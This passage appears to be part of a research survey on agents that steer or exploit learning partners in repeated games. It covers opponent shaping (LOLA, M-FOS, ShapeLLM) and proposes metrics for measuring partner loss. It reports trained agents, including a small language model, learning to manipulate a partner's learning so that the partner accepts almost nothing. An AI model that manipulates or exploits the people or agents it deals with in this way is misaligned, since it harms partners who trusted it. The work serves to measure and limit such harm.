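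If the optimiser picks at random, one number will sometimes get ahead by chance. Both learners then lean towards that number, which makes them more likely to agree. If the optimiser instead alternates between 0 and 1, neither number gets more than one round ahead. The learners then stay close to 50–50 and disagree about half the time, which is the maximum for two learners with the same probabilities.

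Alternating therefore beats every fixed strategy, even though each learner has vanishing swap regret. Collina and colleagues prove an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, so the example shows only that individual guarantees aren't always enough. The learners also lose almost nothing compared with facing an optimiser who tosses a fair coin, since they match the optimiser about half the time in both cases.

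Collina and colleagues construct a coordinated set of algorithms that protects the learners if they all follow it. These algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium among the learners in every round, and no efficient method is known for doing this in general. The paper also proves that any algorithms that jointly protect the learners and give each one no regret must solve a problem about as hard as computing that equilibrium.

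### How hard it is to steer well

Finding the best way to steer a learner is also hard, even for an optimiser that knows the payoffs and exactly how the learner's algorithm works. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that no efficient program can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, even if the optimiser can randomise.

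The proof builds games in which the optimiser must spend rounds making an option attractive to the learner before it can collect the reward. Some pairs of options are incompatible, so preparing both limits what the optimiser can collect. Choosing the best combination of options is as hard as finding a large set of points in a network with no two linked, which is a classic hard problem.

Zero-sum games are much easier for the optimiser. It can play a best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round, and its total payoff will fall short of the best possible plan's by no more than the limit on the learner's regret.

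The hardness result means that no efficient method can calculate, for every game, the most an agent could gain by steering. This gives a partner little reassurance, because an agent can profit without finding the best plan. The two-phase plans against the three-action learner and the buyer were profitable and needed only simple arithmetic. The result is more of an obstacle for an evaluator who wants to know the maximum gain.

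A more practical limit is that the optimiser may not know the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that, without this knowledge, an optimiser can't guarantee itself even the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. In some cases it can secure that value if it knows enough about how the learner updates its strategy, because it can then work out the payoffs from the learner's behaviour.

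A learner can also take advantage of the optimiser's uncertainty. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner that acts as if its payoffs were different. The learner punishes the optimiser for strategies that would lead to the Stackelberg outcome and otherwise follows a normal no-swap-regret algorithm. The optimiser may then give up its Stackelberg strategy even if it received correct advice about the game, while the learner keeps its swap regret low.

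## Experiments in which trained agents exploit learning partners

Deng and colleagues worked out their optimiser's plan by hand from the learner's payoffs. Machine-learning researchers have instead trained agents to find such plans by rewarding each agent for what it earns after a partner has learned from playing with it.

### From LOLA to M-FOS

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) began this line of work with LOLA, a method they present in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They contrast it with naive learning, in which an agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. A naive learner adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its strategy, in the direction that would most raise its payoff against the partner's current strategy.

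Write x for the agent's parameters, y for the partner's, and V(x, y) for the agent's expected payoff. A naive learner tries to increase V(x, y), while a LOLA agent tries to increase

V(x, y + Δy),

where Δy is the adjustment that a naive partner would make after playing against x. Because Δy depends on x, the agent can raise its own payoff by changing what the partner learns.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma studied, the agent can't steer its partner's learning away from defection, because defecting earns the partner exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the agent does. In the repeated game, the agent can make cooperation more profitable for the partner by reciprocating it more reliably.

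Two naive learners in the repeated game usually ended up defecting, but two LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, reports that the researchers had not expected this.

LOLA looks only one update ahead, and it assumes the partner is a naive learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions with a method called M-FOS, which treats a whole episode of the repeated game as one move in a larger game. The agent chooses a strategy, the two play the episode, and the partner updates by whatever algorithm it uses. The agent then chooses its next strategy. In the simplest games this cycle repeats 100 times, and training rewards the agent for its total payoff over all the episodes. The agent can therefore gain by accepting a lower payoff in an early episode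 if that makes the partner more cooperative later.

M-FOS agents learned the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had described ten years earlier. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), once a naive learner cooperated consistently, the agent also switched back and forth between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund had predicted that extortioners would be tempted to do this.

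The same method also produced cooperation. When Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the naive partners in training with other M-FOS agents, the agents learned to reciprocate. The M-FOS agent also led a naive partner towards cooperation in the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2 points. Two greedy players can expect to score 0 each.

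### Steering a language model

M-FOS needs one network to play the game and another to choose that network's strategy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified this design. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) then adapted the simplified version to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, calling it ShapeLLM.

Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each prompt described the game and asked for a one-letter answer. An ordinary learner saw only the result of the previous round, while the steering agent also saw a running count of each outcome.

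Each training trial had five consecutive 20-round episodes. The partner updated its parameters after every episode, using a standard reinforcement-learning method to increase its own payoff. The steering agent updated its parameters only at the end of the trial, to increase its total payoff over all five episodes. Its running count carried over from one episode to the next, so it could detect changes in the partner's behaviour without access to the partner's parameters.

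Garcia Segura and colleagues first tested three games in which one player can gain at the other's expense. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In matching pennies, which is zero-sum, the steering agent wins 1 if the two players choose the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.

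After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round over five training runs with different random seeds, or ten for the ordinary learners in chicken.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Steering agent | Steering agent's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

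In the prisoner's dilemma, the steering agent must have defected against a cooperating partner in at least 96% of rounds to produce these average payoffs. Extortion can't earn this much, because it leaves the partner at least the mutual-defection payoff of 1, which limits the agent's average to at most 3.67 in this game. The steered partner averaged 0.10, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting.

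The steering agent reached this result by first cutting its cooperation sharply, then holding it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reducing it slowly to almost nothing.

It is less clear why the partner kept cooperating for so little reward. One likely reason is that a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting would earn it more reward. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers listed the actions in the opposite order, both models began by cooperating almost every time, and in some runs neither changed its behavior until the researchers added a reward for trying both actions.

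In chicken, the average of 2.00 for ordinary learners combines two kinds of run. In each run, one player learned to go straight and the other to swerve, and chance determined who did which. The steering agent went straight early in training and consistently got the better role.

### How far to trust the steering results

The steering agent has more information than its partner, which could explain its advantage. To check this, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the extra information made no real difference.

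In chicken, the better-informed learner came out ahead at first, with 2.60 to its partner's 1.38, but its partner happened to start with a strong tendency to swerve. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the partner's actions, this tendency disappeared, and the better-informed learner got only 1.00 while its partner got 3.00. A ShapeLLM agent facing that same partner got 2.99.

The researchers used the same method to vary how often the partner cooperated before training, choosing letters that produced cooperation rates of about 75%, 50% or 25%. The partner's final payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 respectively, so the partners that cooperated most at the start ended up with the least. Presenting the payoffs as a table in the prompt made the largest difference, reducing the steering agent's payoff to 3.50 and raising the partner's to 0.53.

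The matching-pennies result, a loss of 0.99 per round, needs more caution because a carefully tuned agent was playing a slow learner. At the usual settings, ordinary learners in this game settled into predictable play instead of the equilibrium, so the researchers cut the learners' rate to a tenth. They also tuned the steering agent separately for each game, and in matching pennies its learning rate was more than twice its partner's. A partner that used exponential weights could not keep losing at that rate.

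The payoffs also come from games played after training ended. They show what the partner had learned to accept, but not what it gained or lost while learning, or whether it would have recovered with more training.

### Steering that benefits the partner

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether steering could help both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, they raised the steering agent's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. Two ordinary learners got 1.00 each with the original payoffs. With the steering agent, the partner's payoff rose to 2.86, close to the 3 it would get from full cooperation. The steering agent got 5.88, but that figure includes the extra reward.

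In the stag hunt, the researchers didn't need to change the steering agent's payoffs. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Ordinary learners settled on hare in nine out of ten runs and averaged 1.30 each across all runs. With a steering agent, every run ended with both players hunting stag, and both averaged 3.96.

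All these experiments used the same method, but a partner in the prisoner's dilemma ended up with a payoff of 0.10 or 2.86 depending on what the steering agent was rewarded for, so the ability to steer is not in itself harmful. But even a well-meant reward can have a lopsided result. When the researchers rewarded the steering agent for the sum of both players' payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected, which is the best possible outcome for the partner and the worst for the steering agent under the original payoffs.

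All the ShapeLLM experiments used one small model, games with two players and two actions, and single-letter answers. Larger models might be better at steering or at resisting it. Models that can talk to each other could also make promises, threats or false claims, which these games don't allow.

### Mutual extortion and cooperation

The partners in ShapeLLM learn by changing their parameters between episodes. A network with memory can also adapt within an episode, while its parameters stay fixed, by responding to what has happened so far. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it means freezing a model's parameters doesn't necessarily stop it from learning about its partner.

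Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied such agents in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator −1. The agents were small recurrent networks, which carry information from one round to the next.

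The researchers first trained an agent against thousands of simple strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agent didn't know which strategy it was facing, so it learned to work this out during the episode and adapt towards a best response. The researchers then froze its parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion. It exploited the first agent's readiness to adapt, getting it to cooperate while taking the larger share of the payoffs.

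How much the extortioner earned depended on the training method. With the researchers' own method, in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and plans ahead, it earned about 0.9 per round. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, it earned about 1.25, which is more than mutual cooperation pays. In that case, the adaptive partner could have averaged at most 0.5, half of what mutual cooperation pays.

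This second stage in effect tested how exploitable the adaptive partner was. It found that adaptability can be a weakness, but it didn't measure how exploitable the extortioner was.

The researchers next trained two extortioners against each other. Adami and Hintze found that fixed extortion strategies do badly against each other, but these agents could still adapt. Each agent's attempts at extortion made cooperation more profitable for the other, and both became more cooperative, first within episodes and then through changes to their parameters.

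The process also worked without separate stages. Weis and colleagues trained agents that played half their games with each other and half with the random strategies, and these agents learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the random strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect. Because they didn't need to identify their partners, they apparently never developed the adaptability that makes agents open to extortion, and so never pressured each other to cooperate.

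When two agents can each exploit the other's learning, both can end up better off. Naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma tend to end up in mutual defection, but an agent that can exploit its partner's learning has a reason to move away from defection. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes how training M-FOS agents against naive learners commonly led to exploitation, while training them against each other led to reciprocity.

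The reply depends on both agents being able to steer each other. In the second stage, the frozen partner could adapt its moves but couldn't learn to extort in return, and the other agent kept exploiting it. Partway through the mixed training, the agents also defected heavily against simple strategies that didn't reciprocate the way tit-for-tat does. So agents that cooperate with their equals may still exploit partners that can't retaliate.

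With the standard training method, pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could carry over to large language models, which also learn in context, but they tested only small networks in one game.

### The missing comparison

None of these papers appears to report both a steering agent's exploitability score and its effect on a learning partner, so they don't directly compare the two.

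Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent could exploit LOLA by anticipating its updates, and found no additional gain. This rules out exploitation only by learners that follow similar update rules.

The play that ShapeLLM's agents settled on gives a rough idea of what a comparison might show. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the payoffs, not measured, and assume that each agent would keep playing the same way whatever its partner did.

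| Game | Steering agent's settled play | Measured payoff of the learning partner | Agent's shortfall from its security level | Payoff of a best-responding partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defect | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | a predictable sequence | −0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | go straight | 1.01 | 6 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | hunt stag | 3.96 | 1 | 4 |

The agent that left its partner almost nothing in the prisoner's dilemma would have a perfect exploitability score, better than that of the agent that tripled its partner's payoff in the stag hunt.

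In matching pennies, by contrast, the steering agent would have a bad exploitability score and also inflict a heavy loss on its partner. To win 99.5% of rounds, the agent must choose moves that are almost completely predictable from the history of play. A learner stuck in its own predictable pattern loses to such an agent, but an opponent that knew the agent's strategy could win.

The assumption behind these calculations may well be wrong. For instance, the agent in the prisoner's dilemma might respond to repeated defections by cooperating so that its partner will cooperate again, and a hostile opponent could exploit that.

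Piche and colleagues, whose trained models led a would-be exploiter to cooperate, come closest to a real comparison. Their training method, Advantage Alignment, is also a form of steering. It reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent's recent play has gone well for the agent, and discourages those actions when it has gone badly.

An agent trained with Advantage Alignment was less generous to a partner that didn't adapt. Piche and colleagues tested it in Trust-and-Split, a game in which the models exchange messages and then divide coins, by pairing it with models trained to maximise the two players' combined payoff. These cooperative models averaged 49.9 with each other but only 37.1 with the Advantage Alignment agent, which got 44.9. With a greedy agent, they averaged 17.5. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs ended in greedy play, which may account for part of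 the cooperative models' lower payoff against that agent.

These results cover a trained exploiter and a frozen partner, but not the payoffs a learner gave up while learning to cooperate. Piche and colleagues' evidence of robustness is also limited to the opponents they tried, with no worst-case guarantee.

A full comparison would put one finished steering agent through three tests, with the same game and payoffs each time:

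1. **A best responder.** Several exploiters train against the agent until they stop improving. Some maximise their own payoff and others minimise the agent's, because outside zero-sum games these can require different strategies.
2. **Frozen partners.** The agent plays partners with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, tit-for-tat and a snapshot of an ordinary learner. The evaluator records each partner's payoff.
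3. **Learning partners.** The agent plays new learners that it didn't meet in training. The evaluator records their payoffs from the first round onwards and compares them with what identical learners get from an ordinary partner.

The evaluator would have to freeze the agent's parameters but leave its memory working. A ShapeLLM agent uses its count of earlier outcomes to respond to a partner's learning, so resetting the count after each episode would remove part of the behaviour under test. The exploiters would therefore need to play whole trials of 100 rounds, not single episodes.

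To settle the dispute, the evaluator would need to repeat the tests on many agents, including ordinary learners and agents trained to steer towards cooperation, and check whether those with worse exploitability scores also leave learning partners with lower payoffs. If they reliably do, exploitability could serve as a warning sign of harm even though it doesn't measure harm directly. Such a study could start small, since Garcia Segura and colleagues did all their training on a single graphics processor.

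## Measures that count what the partner loses

A study that compared exploitability with harm would also need to measure how much each agent's partners lose, which requires looking at the partners' payoffs. An inverse metric does this by measuring what an agent does to its partners instead of what they could do to it.

### Exploitation scores in zero-sum games

Game researchers already have an inverse metric, which counts what the partner loses, but they treat it as a measure of skill. In a two-player zero-sum game, the amount an agent wins above the game's value, u(p, q) − v, is its partner's loss. A record of a poker program's winnings against weak opponents is therefore also a record of their losses.

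Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, plotted these winnings against exploitability for two-player Texas hold'em. They wanted strategies that profit from a suspected habit of the opponent without risking too much if the suspicion is wrong. In their method, the restricted Nash response, q is the suspected strategy, π is the probability that the opponent follows it, and r is any other reply. The agent chooses the strategy p that maximises

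π × u(p, q) + (1 − π) × min over r of u(p, r).

A higher π puts more weight on exploiting the habit and less on safety.

The same trade-off exists in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an agent expects its partner to play rock every time. The table lists five strategies it could use for a single round. In the fourth, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to play paper or a uniformly random move.

| Agent's strategy | Probability of rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability | Loss of a partner who plays rock |
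|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly more paper | 0.33, 0.43, 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No scissors | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Half uniform, half paper | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always paper | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that never plays scissors has a better exploitability score than the half-and-half agent, but it takes more from the partner. Still, this partner's loss in a single round can't be more than twice the agent's exploitability. The loss is the probability of paper minus that of scissors, which equals (paper − rock) + (rock − scissors), and neither difference can exceed the exploitability.

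The ceiling almost disappears in a long match. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent cannot exploit its partner without any risk, but if it accepts a tiny risk, it can use its expected winnings to take larger ones. Suppose it is willing to lose 0.01 points, in expectation, over a match of 1,000 rounds. In the first round, it shifts a little probability from scissors to paper, risking 0.01 points for an expected gain of 0.02 if the partner plays rock. If the partner does play rock, the agent can risk 0.03 in the second round, then 0.09, 0.27 and 0.81 as long as the partner keeps playing rock. From the sixth round on, it can play paper every time. If the partner ever plays anything but rock, the agent switches to playing all three moves with equal probability for the rest of the match.

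No opponent can expect to win more than 0.01 points from this agent over the whole match, but a partner who always plays rock loses about 997 of a possible 1,000.

Lanctot and colleagues report both sides of this trade-off for their population of 43 rock-paper-scissors programs. Write G(i, j) for the points that program i wins from program j in a 1,000-round match. Then

population return of i = average over j of G(i, j),

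within-population exploitability of i = maximum over j of G(j, i).

Since the game's value is zero, the population return is the average partner's loss. The researchers also subtract exploitability from the return to get an aggregate score.

| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
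| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Uniform play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

Greenberg, which won the second of the two original competitions, has about the same exploitability as uniform play. But it takes 288 points per match from the average program, while uniform play takes nothing.

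The aggregate score separates them, but it counts the partners' losses in the agent's favor. That makes sense in a competition. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither of their two measures is generally enough alone, because a good agent should both win a lot and be hard to exploit. Someone assessing harm also needs both numbers, but would count a high population return against the agent.

Ganzfried and Sun say that learning to exploit opponents' weaknesses is desirable in all classes of games. They suggest that their model of hidden information could describe an advertising auction as well as poker. In an auction, the exploited opponent may be a business that never agreed to a contest of skill.

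### Why the largest possible loss is not useful

Exploitability is the most that any opponent could win from the agent. Its plain mirror image would be the most that any partner could lose to the agent:

max over q of [u(p, q) − v].

This measure fails because it picks out the partner that is worst at protecting its own payoff. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with a forfeit action, a partner who always forfeits loses 1 per round to every agent. No partner can lose more than that, so every agent gets the same score. The measure would fail in chess too, since a player can resign on the first move against anyone.

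In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the largest loss a partner can suffer varies between agents, but it can be a misleading score. Relative to the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation, that loss is 3 against an agent that always defects, 2 against either a factor-3 extortioner or tit-for-tat, and 0 against an agent that always cooperates. Tit-for-tat gets the same score as the extortioner because a partner could choose to defect forever, which leaves both players with 1 point per round.

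Exploitability assumes an opponent that wants to do well, as many real opponents do, while its mirror image assumes a partner that wants to do as badly as possible.

The evaluator therefore has to limit which partners count. *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling) proposes measuring a strategy's playing strength with response functions, which are rules for how an opponent replies to it. An inverse metric can similarly consider only partners that a reasonable learning rule could produce.

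One workable standard is a competent learner, a partner whose regret per round stays below a stated limit whatever the agent does. In a zero-sum game, such a partner's average loss can't exceed that limit. For well-tuned exponential weights, the limit totals about 133 points over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

Greenberg takes more than twice that from the average program in the population, so competent learners could not have lost even half as much. This is not surprising, because 18 of the 43 programs were seed programs, many of them very simple, and the organisers had told entrants that some opponents would be weak.

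The restriction has a cost. It leaves out beginners and other weak partners, who may be the people an evaluator most wants to protect. An evaluator can still include them by comparing the agent with a reference agent:

excess loss = partner's payoff with the reference agent − partner's payoff with the evaluated agent.

With uniform play as the reference, a partner who always forfeits has an excess loss of zero against any agent. A partner who always plays rock has an excess loss of 1 per round against an agent that always plays paper. The comparison removes the losses the partner would have suffered anyway and keeps those that depend on the agent.

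### Partner loss over a learning run

In a general-sum game, the evaluator has to measure the partner's payoff directly, because the agent's payoff no longer determines it. Suppose the partner learns over T rounds and earns w₁ in the first round, w₂ in the second, and so on. If B is its payoff per round in the baseline case, then

partner loss = B − (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T) / T.

The sum starts with the first round, so it includes whatever the partner loses while learning. The result depends heavily on B, so the evaluator should state B.

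Reporting the agent's gain beside this figure is useful. The gain is the agent's average payoff minus its own payoff in the baseline case. In a zero-sum game, the gain and the loss are equal, but in other games they can differ widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the steered language model got 0.10 and the steering agent got 3.96. Two ordinary learners got 1.00 each, so against that baseline the partner lost 0.90 and the agent gained 2.96. In the pricing simulation, the buyers lost almost four times what the sellers gained. An agent might also cause a loss without gaining anything, which would suggest carelessness or a badly chosen objective rather than exploitation.

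To see whether learning itself made things worse, the evaluator can run the same partner twice from the same starting point, once with its learning switched on and once frozen:

extra loss from learning = frozen partner's average payoff − learning partner's average payoff.

This measure doesn't need a baseline, because B cancels out. A positive result means that the partner would have done better by never learning.

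However, the measure can miss steering. If the agent fixed its moves in advance, a frozen partner would have faced the same moves, so that partner can't do noticeably better than a no-regret learner. In the game of Deng and colleagues, no partner frozen on a single action would have beaten the steered learner's total of 0, although a partner that knew the agent's moves in advance could have earned 505.

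A positive figure is therefore informative, but a figure of zero does not rule out harm. The evaluator should also run the same learner with an ordinary agent and use the learner's payoff in that run as the baseline.

A single learner might happen to be unusually resistant or unusually gullible, so the evaluator needs a panel of partners. The worst case is then

panel worst case = max over q in the panel of partner loss(q).

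A report should give the average loss over the panel alongside the worst case. An agent that makes every partner lose 0.1 points per round has the same average as one that makes one partner in ten lose 1 point per round and leaves the rest unharmed, but their worst cases are 0.1 and 1.

### What a perfect reply would have saved

Some losses would have occurred however well the partner replied, while others were the result of a poor reply. A simple piece of algebra, not a published measure, separates them. Write R for the average payoff that a best-responding partner would get from the same agent over the same run, and W for the actual partner's average payoff. Adding and subtracting R gives

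B − W = (B − R) + (R − W).

B − R is the unavoidable part, the shortfall that would remain even if the partner replied perfectly. R − W is the avoidable part, the payoff the partner missed. In a two-player zero-sum game, with the partner's share of the value as the baseline, the unavoidable part is −e(p) and the avoidable part is the partner's mistake, m. The split then reduces to the earlier identity L = m − e(p).

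For the steered language model, B is 1.00 and W is 0.10. The model could have secured at least 1 per round by always defecting, so R is at least 1, and the whole loss of 0.90 was avoidable. If the steering agent would have answered defection with renewed cooperation, R would be above 1. The unavoidable part would then be negative and the avoidable part more than 0.90, but the two would still add up to 0.90.

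The table shows the split for this case and others from theory and experiments on extortion and steering. All payoffs are per round. For the students, each point is worth ten cents.

| Case | Baseline, B | Best-response payoff, R | Actual payoff, W | Unavoidable part | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered language model, compared with ordinary learners | 1.00 | at least 1.00 | 0.10 | at most 0 | at least 0.90 |
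| Full cooperator facing a factor-3 extortioner, compared with mutual cooperation | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Students facing the strong extortioner, compared with mutual cooperation | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Students facing the strongly generous program, compared with mutual cooperation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Buyer lured by free items, compared with a constant price of 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
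| Learner steered to play Right, compared with the Stackelberg outcome | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | −0.505 | 0.505 |

The steered model and the extortioner's partner both lose about 1 point per round. The model could have avoided its loss by defecting, but the extortioner's partner is already playing a best response. The students could have avoided only part of their loss, the money they gave up to punish the extortioner.

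In the last row, the total loss is zero because the two parts cancel. The optimiser's plan would have benefited a partner that knew it, but the actual learner got none of that benefit. An evaluator who reported only the total would miss this.

If the exploiters in an ordinary exploitability test maximise their own payoff, the evaluator can estimate R by recording what the best of them earns. But a best responder has no avoidable loss, so to measure that part, the evaluator also has to run partners that reply imperfectly.

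If the exploiter falls short of a true best response, the estimate of R is too low. The unavoidable part then looks too large and the avoidable part too small.

Calling a loss "avoidable" also doesn't mean that the partner is to blame. The learner in the last row could have earned the missing 0.505 only with advance information about when the optimiser would switch, which its experience could not have provided.

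### What Melting Pot and CoopEval record

The closest existing measure to partner loss is part of Melting Pot, a DeepMind suite for testing groups of learning agents. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) mix the agents under evaluation, called the focal population, with a background population of pre-trained bots that the agents have never met. In one game, Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. A player that leaves the cleaning to others can do well at their expense.

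The main score is the focal population's average return. Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring the background population's average return to see whether the focal agents have made it worse off. They say this could reveal side effects that don't hurt the focal agents themselves, and may indicate how the agents would affect people. They also suggest checking whether any harm or benefit is spread evenly across the background players.

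Their proposal needs a baseline to measure partner loss. The evaluator could run the same scenario with a reference population in the focal seats, record the bots' average return, and subtract the bots' average return when the evaluated agents fill those seats. The difference is the excess loss relative to a reference agent, averaged over the bots. Because the bots are pre-trained, this measure would not show what happens to a partner that is still learning.

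*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite from about 80 test scenarios to more than 250 and kept the background return as a secondary metric. The paper says that the main metric has to be easy to interpret and work across the whole suite. The total return of all players, for example, can't distinguish between agents in zero-sum games, where it is always zero.

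The choice of main metric matters because contestants optimise for it. A Melting Pot contest drew 23 teams and scored their entries on the focal population's return in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't call for prosocial abilities, and that some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at cooperating. According to the organisers, the winner used a policy hard-coded for particular games.

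Tešić and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each entry's prosocial abilities from its scores in scenarios that demand them. Those scores are the focal population's own returns, so even the profile of prosocial abilities does not directly measure how the background players fared.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with language models, pairing six models in every combination across four social dilemmas. They tested each dilemma as it stood and with arrangements meant to support cooperation, such as repeated play or binding contracts. They argue that in general-sum games an agent's performance can be measured only relative to a population. Their three metrics all assess how well a model does for itself: its average payoff, its payoff after better-performing models have spread through the population, and its ranking under a method that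 extends the idea of Elo ratings.

Their results still contain information about partners. The researchers rescaled payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. In the unmodified games, GPT-4o averaged −0.132, while each of the other five models averaged between 0.085 and 0.143. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and the others nearly always defected, so it did worse than if everyone had defected. The benchmark ranks it last for this, below the models that took advantage of its cooperation.

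With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than the 1 that full cooperation pays. In all four games, no outcome has a higher combined payoff than full cooperation, and the contracts only move payoffs between players, so the model's partners must have averaged less than 1. Whether they lost anything depends on the baseline, since they may still have done better than under universal defection. Tewolde and colleagues publish the payoffs for every match-up, so anyone could calculate a partner-loss table without new experiments.

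### Counting harmful actions and testing the victim

A benchmark can also record what the agent does instead of what the partner gets. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and 50 people in 24 games. For the single-round prisoner's dilemma, it reports an ExploitRate, which is how often a model defects while its opponent cooperates. Each such defection leaves the partner with 0 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, so in this game the rate can be converted directly into the partner's loss.

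ExploitRate is one of four equally weighted indicators of behaviour in that game, and another rises with the model's own payoff. If the highest possible payoff is the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, a model that defects gets the full payoff score and one that cooperates gets 60% of it. The cooperative model still scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.25, because it does better on the other three indicators.

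The researchers don't use ExploitRate in the other 23 games, although several of them have related counts. In a lending game, they record how often a borrower defaults. Each default counts once, even though a default on a loan of 10 units costs the lender ten times as much as a default on a loan of 1. In an auction game where bidders can collude, one indicator penalises collusion, but another rewards a cartel that holds together. The cartel's gains come at the expense of the seller, who isn't one of the players.

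*SODE* covers extortion but puts the evaluated model in the victim's place. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had small language models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against the kinds of extortionate and generous programs that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski used with students. One of their metrics is

cooperation rate against generous programs − cooperation rate against extortionate programs.

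A high score means the model can tell the two kinds of partner apart and adjusts its behaviour. A second metric is how much less often a model cooperates after its partner betrays it than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues found that models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them.

These metrics measure how a model responds to being exploited, not how much it loses. The students in the original experiment would score 0.335 on the formula above, but they reduced their own earnings by resisting extortion. Similarly, a model with a higher score could lose more.

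These tests also do not show whether the evaluated model would extort others. To find out, an evaluator could reverse the roles and use the compliant models as partners. They would be useful in a panel because they readily keep cooperating after a betrayal, which would give an agent inclined to exploit others the opportunity to do so.

### Choosing the panel

The results of any inverse metric depend on the panel. If Lanctot and colleagues added 43 copies of the uniform player to their population, Greenberg's population return would fall from 288 to about 144, although Greenberg would be unchanged. Two partner-loss figures are comparable only if they come from the same panel. The evaluator should publish each partner's result as well as the average.

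Small details of a partner's setup can matter as much as its learning method. In steering experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, presenting the payoffs as a table in the prompt roughly halved the partner's loss in the prisoner's dilemma. A good panel would therefore include several versions of each learner, with different starting habits, learning speeds and prompts.

The panel should also include different kinds of learner, such as mean-based and no-swap-regret algorithms, since some are easier to steer than others. It should include language models that learn within a conversation, because they may have other weaknesses. Some frozen partners are useful for comparison, as are human participants if the agent will deal with people. As in Melting Pot, developers should not be able to train on the panel, or they could teach an agent to treat only those partners well.

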